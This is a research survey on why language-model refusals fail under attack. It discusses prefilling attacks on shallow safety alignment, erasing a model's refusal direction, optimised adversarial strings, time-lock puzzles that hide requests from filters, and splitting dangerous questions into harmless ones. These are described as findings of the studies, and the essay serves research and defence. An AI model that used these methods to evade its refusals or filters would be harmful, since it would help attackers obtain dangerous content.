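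Wei and colleagues tested the leading models of their time, but only from outside, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. In Franco's 2026 tests, fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic has closed most of the well-known mismatches, whether by training or with filters. Persuasive cover stories still work far more often. Competing objectives could explain this, since a good story makes a refusal look unhelpful, but so could the model misjudging which requests are harmful.

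### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_2\mid x,h_1)\times\pi(h_3\mid x,h_1,h_2)\times\cdots$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first word. The model will then almost never start a harmful answer, but if something gets it past the first word, it will finish the answer as readily as before training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) called this shallow safety alignment and looked for it in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

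Researchers first tested versions of Llama and Gemma that had no safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a standard test. When the researchers made its replies begin with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pretrained model can therefore already complete a refusal, so safety training has to teach it little more than how to begin one.

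To test whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At each token of each answer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the RLHF objective, between the predictions of the safety-trained chat model and those of its pretrained version. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The team then started the chat model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue. Llama-2 almost never produced harmful content without prefilling, but it did so 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% of the time with forty.

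In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at switching to a refusal after one. Human demonstrations don't provide this practice either, because people don't naturally write half of a dangerous answer and then refuse to finish it.

Yet the RLHF objective itself doesn't favour shallow refusals. Take the formula for the ideal policy and suppose that the first $k$ tokens are already fixed. The rest of the answer then follows

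$$\pi^*(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reward affects the ideal policy as much in the middle of an answer as at the start. Suppose the original model would break off a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores breaking off one point higher than carrying on. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would break off about 96% of the time, however late in the answer. Real models don't do this because training never puts them partway through a harmful answer, and perhaps also because their reward models have never seen such answers. On this diagnosis, the problem lies more in the examples and the sampling than in the training objective. Qi and colleagues reduced it considerably by fine-tuning on artificial examples of recovery.

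Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. Training changes a network most where its predictions are poor. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest well, so the later words teach it little. They prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the pretrained model gives each later token in the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the training signal from those tokens is limited by

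$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a limit on how strongly the network's raw scores respond to changes in its weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $0.14\,C$.

The theorem provides weaker support than it seems to. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities of later tokens were around 0.5. The limit is then $C$, which every network satisfies anyway. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. Their experiments also show that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal can turn the answer harmful too, which longer protection at the start wouldn't prevent.

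Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extend the claim to RLHF in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They attribute the weak signal to the way all language models learn from sequences of tokens, which would make it common to every kind of fine-tuning. But the way developers run preference training affects how shallow the result is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that kept DPO but ordered the preference data by difficulty. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

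Shallow refusals are also the best documented of these weaknesses in large models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges both rated the answer seriously helpful. The best single type of prefill worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

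At least one closed model has had the same problem. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. It did better than gpt-oss, which fell below 10% after 25 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals where the model changed the subject without apologising. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls shallow alignment a known fault of current models, but the evidence it cites is the 2024 work by Qi and colleagues.

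Someone with only a chat window can't write the start of the model's reply, which limits the direct use of prefilling. But a prompt can make an agreeable opening more likely, and the automated search that Zou's team introduced in 2023 looks for prompts that do this. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a disguised request got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin a dangerous sentence before its internal activity reflected the topic. The model then carried on, partly because stopping would have broken the grammar. When the researchers changed the request to a harmless question about detecting bombs, the model refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one.

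### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusals inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point in a certain direction sometimes corresponds to a recognisable change, such as a more positive tone in the text.

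In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at different layers and positions and kept the direction that worked best. Erasing that direction from a model's activations made it answer many harmful requests that it had refused before, with little effect on most of its other abilities. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

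In principle, anyone who has a model's weights can make the erasure permanent. The finding is also somewhat relevant to attackers who can only write prompts. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a hostile string to a harmful request reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. With the hostile string present, the parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This is a plausible account of how such attacks work, but it rests on one string and one small model.

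Controlling refusal through a single direction isn't necessarily a flaw. Any system that chooses between answering and refusing has to combine its evidence somewhere, and a network could do that along one direction and still be very hard to jailbreak with prompts. The direction makes refusals easy to remove for someone who can modify the model's internals. How well refusals withstand prompts depends on how reliably the rest of the network activates that direction.

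The single direction is also a simplification. Erasing it had uneven effects even in the original study. With it erased, Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of harmful requests in one test, while Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% with its default safety instructions and 62.9% without them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* describes a search in two small models for sets of internal features that together produce refusals, and for interactions between those features that a single direction would miss.

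*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles these results. It compares 11 types of refusal and similar responses, from declining to help with crimes to saying a question is too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different types typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests.

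For defenders, the more important finding may be that attacks don't all work in the same way. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods, and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on every model, and more than 80% on three of the five, when tested on attack methods they had been trained on. On a method left out of training, their average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many did worse than a coin toss. A defence built around the internal signs of known attacks may therefore miss a new one.

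Some studies separate recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction active. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the open models they tested with prefilling. They inserted a marker of the kind that normally opens the model's turn, and a simple classifier using the activations there could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. In these cases the network failed to refuse even though it contained the information it needed to do so.

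The refusal direction can't be a product of RLHF alone. The Gemma and Llama models in Arditi's study had gone through preference training, but the Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning, and all of them had a refusal direction. Researchers have found similar directions for truth, sentiment and humour, so language models seem to commonly represent concepts this way. The evidence comes entirely from open models, most of them small and now old, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for leading commercial models.

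### Whether reinforcement learning generalises badly

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) attributes these gaps more directly to reinforcement learning. It starts from research suggesting that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities but doesn't give it new ones. The reweighting formula implies the same. Shida and colleagues infer that safety training makes a model refuse more often in familiar situations but is unlikely to teach it to handle unfamiliar ones.

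Shida and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI trained it with RLHF and with methods that teach it to reason about safety and to rank instructions by their source. The test used ten prompts in each of seven categories, including biological weapons, malware and fraud. One familiar jailbreak technique had an attack success rate of 14.3%. Combining it with two others raised the rate to 71.4%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together.

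The attack success rates are less precise than they look. The paper defines them as shares of responses, but every rate in its comparison of techniques is exactly a number of categories divided by seven. The single technique seems to have worked in one category and the combination in five. If both were equally effective, a gap that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in ten. A pair of techniques also reached 71.4%, or five of seven, so the third added nothing measurable. The comparison gives no results for the other two techniques on their own, and one of them might account for most of the combination's success.

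An even larger problem is that the study has no control. To show that reinforcement learning caused the failure, Shida and colleagues would have needed to test a version of the same model that had learned to refuse in another way, but they tested only the finished model. Their result fits mismatched generalisation well, since a combination of known techniques is an unfamiliar input, but it gives no reason to think that supervised fine-tuning would have generalised better.

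Studies comparing supervised safety training with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised safety training for reasoning models worked well on some model families and much less well on others, while reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently and with less data. The Tülu 3 models, by contrast, became more vulnerable to one attack after preference training and reinforcement learning. These studies used different models, data and attacks, so they don't show that either method is better in general, but they make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the gaps.

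### A rule with no grey areas

A refusal can fail because training poorly defined what counts as harmful, or because the model doesn't reliably follow a rule that training made clear. Real jailbreaks involve both problems. If a model answers a question about lethal doses from someone who claims to be a nurse, it may have misjudged a hard case or failed to apply a clear rule to an unusual prompt.

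In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated these failures by defining an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid it. Every preference label was correct because a computer can check for a word without error.

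On ordinary questions, the training worked almost perfectly. Before training, the models avoided the word 11% to 15% of the time. After DPO, all three avoided it on all 285 test questions. The team also tried PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, with a reward model that was never wrong, and the models then avoided the word 90.9% to 100% of the time.

The researchers next used the models' weights to search for strings that would make the trained models say "purple" again. With such a string added to the question, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. More training data didn't fix this. After training on examples of these strings, the models resisted every new string that the team had found by attacking their earlier versions. But the newly trained models avoided the word only 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% of the time when the team ran the search again on them.

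This is the clearest evidence for the second premise because it rules out bad labelling as the explanation. The preferences and the reward model were both perfect, yet the trained model still broke the rule under attack. A program that searches answers for the word and blocks any that contain it would have enforced the rule easily, so the weakness was in relying on the trained model to enforce it.

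The experiment doesn't isolate RLHF as the cause. A network trained to follow a rule on ordinary inputs often breaks the rule on inputs optimised to make it fail, and image classifiers fail in the same way without any preference training. The models were also small, the attackers had access to their weights, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Avoiding a common word may be harder than refusing to discuss nerve agents, since "purple" can turn up in almost any conversation, or easier, since nobody has to decide what the word means. No one has published the same experiment on a model as capable as Fable 5.

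The Purple Problem helps to show that better preference data can improve a model's definition of harm. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, and Anthropic's early workers rewarded evasive answers, so both reward models learned some of their raters' mistakes. Clearer instructions and more careful raters would reduce such errors, including over-refusal. They would not help where the prompt lacks the deciding fact, such as whether a penetration tester has permission to attack a system.

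How reliably a model refuses harmful requests depends more on which situations its training covers than on how accurately people label them. Training on requests in unfamiliar languages, disguised requests and half-finished harmful answers can close those gaps, and the work on shallow alignment shows that the improvement can be large. The Purple Problem shows that an attacker with the model's weights can then look for another gap.

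However, each stage of training made a successful attack harder to find. For one of the models, the search needed a 20-token string and 100 steps before any training. It needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after DPO, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after training on hostile strings. The training did not eliminate attacks, but it made finding one at least 23 times as much work.

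## Proofs that jailbreaks must exist, and what they assume

In the Purple Problem, training on the attacks that one search had found did not stop the next search from finding more. Several teams have tried to prove that some attacks must always remain after training. A proof would support the second premise of the pessimistic argument for every model, including those not yet built. But it would apply to real models only as far as its assumptions hold for them, and a proof that some jailbreak exists doesn't show that anyone can find it.

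### What preference training leaves behind

RLHF makes harmful answers rarer without making any of them impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that they remain possible under any training method that multiplies the probability of each answer by a positive number, as RLHF's ideal policy does. If a model had any chance of giving a harmful answer to a request before training, its chance afterwards is a sum of positive numbers, so it is still above zero.

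The proof needs no assumptions about attackers, but it doesn't show how large the remaining probability is. That depends on the reward. Suppose that a share $h$ of the original model's answers to a request are harmful, and that the reward model scores every safe answer higher than every harmful one by the same gap, $\Delta$. The harmful share after training is then

$$h' = \frac{h\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}{h\,e^{-\Delta/\beta} + (1-h)}$$

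The table shows the result when 20% of the original answers are harmful and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reward gap | Harmful share after training | Average tries per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 5 in 10 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1 | About 1 in 88,000 | 88,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 31 |
| 0 | 20% | 5 |
| −0.2 | 65% | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 2 means that the reward model predicts people will prefer the safe answer 88% of the time. For a plainly worded request, that gap makes harmful answers extremely rare. If an attacker disguises the request well enough to lower the predicted preference to 55%, a gap of 0.2, the share of answers that are harmful rises more than 60 million-fold, to about 3%. The attacker can then expect a harmful answer after a few dozen tries.

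Real models are more complicated than this. Harmful answers don't all get the same score, and a disguise may change the original 20% as well as the reward. The formula describes the ideal policy, which a real network may not follow on an unfamiliar prompt. Many systems discard the least likely words when they generate text, which can reduce a tiny probability to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which calculates the best any method could do with a given reward and starting model, also relies on an ideal reward model.

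Still, the example shows why the theorem is weak support for pessimism. RLHF leaves harmful answers possible, which hardly matters where the reward is right but matters a great deal where it is wrong. The theorem holds in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether developers can keep the gap wide on prompts that attackers haven't invented yet.

### Counting the possible answers

Su and colleagues start from the same leftover probability and try to prove that attackers can reach it. They split each prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). An attacker may change the query but not the concept. For each harmful concept, the model has $n$ possible answers, and its behaviour is a list of $n$ probabilities. A jailbreak is a query that raises the total probability of the harmful answers to at least some small threshold $p$, so that the attacker needs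 about $1/p$ tries to get a harmful answer.

Each list of probabilities is a point in a space, and the proof is about the shape of that space. People can write harmful instructions in a great many ways, and developers supply relatively few refusals. If 2,000 of 10,000 possible answers are harmful and $p$ is 1%, almost every point in the space counts as jailbroken. Su and colleagues also assume that an attacker can move the model's behaviour a distance $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region by changing the query. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

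$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful answers. The term $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training has concentrated models in the part of the space the attacker can't reach.

The conclusion depends heavily on $\gamma_s$. A model at a random point in the space would almost certainly be unsafe, but refusal training is meant to push models into the small safe region. If it works, $\gamma_s$ becomes very large, and the attacker's guaranteed success rate can fall below zero, in which case the proof guarantees nothing. The proof also takes the attacker's reach as given, although people disagree about how far a change of wording can move a well-trained model.

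Su and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty in RLHF that keeps the model close to its starting point, a model that often complies with harmful requests. For prompts labelled as harmful, their remedy instead keeps the new model close to how the old one would have answered if the prompt had included a reminder about ethical standards. If such a reminder cut the original harmful share in the example from 20% to 1%, the share left at a reward gap of 0.2 would fall from 3.3% to about 0.14%.

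The measured gains were smaller. The success rate on HarmBench, averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0% with the modified version. On 100 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The remedy also requires a labeller to identify harmful prompts during training (Su's team used GPT-3.5), so it can't directly help with disguised prompts that the labeller misses.

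*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers another impossibility result. It sets one mathematical requirement for a region of harmful inputs and a different one for a region of harmless inputs, and proves that no single network can meet both exactly. The proof assumes that the functions involved are analytic, which means that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere else in a connected space. A network that met the first requirement exactly would therefore break the second. But the proof doesn't rule out a network that comes extremely close to meeting both, which would be enough for any practical purpose.

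### Long prompts that bring out rare behaviour

The theorem that comes closest to describing a real attack is also one of the oldest. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Before any prompt, the bad writer $P_-$ has a weight of $\alpha$, which safety training can make tiny. A prompt $s$ shifts the weights towards whichever writer was more likely to produce it:

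$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The key assumption is that the two writers stay different. However long the text so far, the next sentence from the bad writer must favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by a factor of at least $e^d$ on average (strictly, the average is over the logarithm). Wolf and colleagues call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the β in RLHF, so $d$ is clearer here. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad writer's average score never rises above some negative value, whatever the prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score within $\epsilon$ of that value or below it, and its length in sentences is

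$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The proof uses a simple averaging argument. If text from the bad writer raises the log odds by more than $d$ per sentence on average, at least one such text must raise them by more than $d$ per sentence. Feeding that text to the model shifts nearly all the weight to the bad writer.

The change can be abrupt. If the bad writer starts with a weight of 1 in 66 million and $d = 5$, its weight is about 5% after three typical sentences and about 88% after four. Safety training that made the bad writer a thousand times rarer would lengthen the necessary prompt by only 1.4 sentences, as would generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one. Protective instructions at the start of the prompt help more, because the attacker's text must grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own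 good replies also lower the bad writer's weight.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities in the formula on Llama 2 models, and their estimates imply prompts of about one to seven sentences when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. No one can extract a bad writer from a real network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model to behave badly and used it as a substitute. Text from the copy made the original chat model switch to bad behaviour after roughly the predicted three sentences. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to continue in the same style than instructions for a weapon. The value of $d$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the pretrained one. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues only conjecture this.

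Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem needs a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and stays easy to tell from the good part. A model that had learned to break off harmful answers, as in the work on shallow alignment, might not contain such a part. Each further harmful sentence would make a return to refusal more likely, so a longer prompt would stop helping the attacker. The theorem assumes that training leaves a persistently bad part in the model, but doesn't prove that it must. It also covers only the next sentence, while most dangerous tasks take a long and accurate answer.

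### Filters that can't read the message

Developers could accept that some prompts will get past the refusals and put a filter around the model. Dutt and colleagues consider filters that may query the model at most $q$ times for each prompt before selecting an output. They state that every such filter lets harmful answers through at some rate above zero.

As stated, this claim can't be right for every filter, since one that always refuses lets nothing through. It makes sense if the filter must return one of the answers it has sampled. Even then, the minimum chance of a harmful answer can be negligible, because a perfect judge would fail only when all $q$ samples were harmful. If 20% of answers are harmful and the filter draws 16 independently, that happens about seven times in a trillion.

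Rates were much higher in the experiments because the filters were crude. They chose among answers mainly by looking for suspicious words, and another keyword test decided which chosen answers were harmful. With Llama 3.2 3B, the harmful share fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With the much larger Nemotron-3-Super, the same filter cut it from 24% to 12% and then 9%. All nine combinations of model and filter in the main results were still improving between 16 and 64 queries, although Dutt and colleagues describe a plateau. They also say their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

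*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous argument using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve. A small example is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get this faster by calculating $2^4$. With large enough numbers, cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do all the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

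The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside ordinary text.

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the solution to a puzzle.
2. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker feeds it the puzzle and the encrypted request instead, so the output looks like any other harmless prompt.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
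4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the hidden message from random numbers.

If time-lock puzzles exist, there are models that no sufficiently fast prompt filter can protect. Assuming a fast filter is reasonable, because a filter as slow and capable as the model would double the computation needed for every answer, and developers would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

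The target model is much less realistic. Ordinary models don't search every prompt for encrypted orders, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may seem contrived. They reply that flaws that look artificial in theory can turn out to be real. In 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason not to trust filters blindly, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, not that Claude or GPT does.

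The theorem also has limited implications for refusal training. The constructed model passes the decrypted request to an ordinary model, and the proof assumes that the ordinary model gives a harmful answer. If the ordinary model refused every harmful request, disguising the request would achieve nothing. The proof therefore shows that a filter may be unable to make up for a failed refusal. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. If they are right, developers have more reason to improve the model's own behaviour, which is the aim of RLHF. Their main results also assume a filter without full access to the model's internals, so they don't cover one that reads its activations.

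Filters on the model's answers have a similar problem. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that perfect output filtering is impossible because a user can ask for the answer in code. For any harmless text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so a filter without information about which codes the user knows must block everything or allow everything. But the model receives the request to encode the answer and can refuse it. A model that reliably refused would never produce the encoded answer, so this theorem, too, matters only after refusal has failed.

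The same paper uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives similar limits from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. These results rule out a perfect checker, but not a useful one. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and still catches a lot of malware. Glukhov and colleagues also note that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite.

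### Harmful tasks made of harmless questions

Some attacks would work even if refusals and filters were perfect. Ransomware consists of functions that ordinary software also needs, such as file encryption. An attacker can ask for each function in a separate conversation and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. The argument needs no special mathematics. If honest users have good reasons to ask each question, a well-trained model should answer all of them, even when an attacker could combine the answers into something dangerous.

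The user does have to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, someone could use a model that will print single letters to spell out any recipe, but only if they already knew the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the danger has to be judged case by case.

A second AI can do some of the user's work. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had small open models do both the splitting and the combining. They selected questions that a safety filter flagged from multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. The small model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model behind the filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. For comparison, the small models also attacked with PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites its prompt.

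The researchers measured how much the attack raised the small model's confidence in the correct answer. If $p_0$ is its confidence before the attack and $p_1$ its confidence afterwards, the score is

$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 50% scores about 0.35. The score is higher when the attacker ends up more certain of the right answer.

| Attacking model | Subject | Splitting the question | Ordinary jailbreak |
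|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Splitting did better than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. It also set off the filter less often. With Mistral in biology, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per splitting attack and 1.15 per jailbreak attack. Splitting probably did better partly because every harmless question yields some information, while a failed jailbreak yields almost none.

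These were exam questions, so someone had already worked out what to ask and listed the possible answers. An attacker would have to do both and then make the plan work in a laboratory. The models and the filter are also from 2024. The experiment is good evidence that small models can automate splitting, but weak evidence about how much splitting would help an attacker.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing protection against splitting makes a model less useful to honest users. Suppose a safeguard ensures that no single reply leaks more than $\epsilon$ of forbidden information. If the replies are independent in the relevant sense, $k$ of them can leak at most $k\epsilon$. To limit the total leak from 100 replies to what one unrestricted reply might leak, the safeguard must hold each reply to a hundredth of that amount. One safeguard that achieves this answers each question with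 1% probability and otherwise returns nothing. Honest users would then get answers to only about one in a hundred of the affected questions.

That safeguard is deliberately simple, and a better one could sacrifice less usefulness, but some loss is unavoidable when honest and malicious users want the same facts. Splitting is therefore an exception to the rule that a model that refuses perfectly gives attackers little uplift. A human expert who answered strangers' questions by post would face the same problem, so it isn't specific to RLHF. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should treat it as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can detect a pattern across one user's questions that no single question reveals.

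### Whether a jailbreak that exists is cheap to find

The existence proofs leave a large gap in the pessimistic argument, because they don't show how hard a jailbreak is to find. A four-digit bicycle lock has a combination that opens it, and a thief needs at most 10,000 tries to find it. A message encrypted with a good 128-bit cipher also has a key that decrypts it, but finding that key at a trillion guesses a second would take about five billion billion years on average.

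Most of the theorems about language models don't establish how hard it is to find a jailbreak. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move the model a certain distance. The hidden messages that Ball and colleagues describe are easy to write, but they work only on a model that decodes them. Wolf and colleagues give the length of a successful prompt, but even a short prompt can be hard to find among all the possible ones.

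Wolf and colleagues also prove that, under the added assumption that the two writers are similar enough in a certain statistical sense, most sufficiently long texts by the bad writer will work. With the values measured on Llama 2, a random sample of about five to 40 sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time. An attacker could produce such text by fine-tuning an open model to imitate the bad writer, as the researchers did, so jailbreaks are easy to find for any model that fits these assumptions.

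The best-defended systems of 2026 don't seem to be that easy to break. FAR.AI's fixed combinations, which included role-play framings, produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers may explain much of this result, but even if jailbreaks exist for a whole system, they evidently aren't always easy to find.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate the search cost directly. Each reply gives the attacker a little information, $I$ bits, about whether an attack will work. They propose that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of $\epsilon$ needs at least

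$$N = \frac{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}{I}$$

queries. At 0.01 bits per reply and a failure rate of 1%, that comes to about 660. Their experiments used seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, and covered jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. When the attacker saw only the answer, success took about a thousand queries. Access to the model's token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and access to its full written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion as the leaked information rose.

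These results give developers a reason to hide a model's reasoning as well as its probabilities. But the formula doesn't give a guaranteed minimum number of queries for a jailbreak. If one reply fully settled a yes-or-no question, it would supply one bit and the attacker would need only that reply, yet the formula would still give about ten queries for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Someone who copies a working jailbreak also needs only one query. The argument works better when the attacker is trying to recover one of a huge number of possible texts, such as a system's hidden instructions. The methods used to estimate $I$ also tend to give too low a figure, which makes the calculated number of queries too high.

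Defenders can fairly reply that strong refusals may be possible even though perfect ones are not. People rely on ciphers and locks that are breakable in principle. Similarly, a refusal would be strong by any sensible standard if every attacker needed a century to find a prompt that overturned it, even if such a prompt provably existed.

It doesn't show that today's refusals are anything like ciphers. Cryptographers can calculate how long it takes to try every key, and they have spent decades publicly looking for shortcuts. They haven't proved that no shortcut exists, and some of their assumptions may fail. Ball and colleagues point out, for example, that quantum computers would break the version of the time-lock puzzle they use. But the assumptions are precise enough that others can try to break them. Nobody has stated a comparable assumption for refusals, such as a well-defined problem that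 an attacker would have to solve to make a model comply.

With a cipher, defenders can also stay ahead reliably by lengthening the key, because each added bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for honest users. No known training method gives model developers an equivalent. In the Purple Problem, training made the search much longer with the method the researchers used, but someone with a better method might need far less time. Attackers can also learn from a model's half-refusal which part of the prompt to change, whereas a codebreaker who tries a wrong key can't learn how close it was to the right one.

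A lock is the closer comparison, because testers rate locks by how long a skilled person with given tools takes to open them. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times are similar ratings. They measure how long known attackers took, and a future attacker could be faster. A burglar has to pick each lock separately, whereas attackers can share a universal jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

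## Ways of making the training itself more robust

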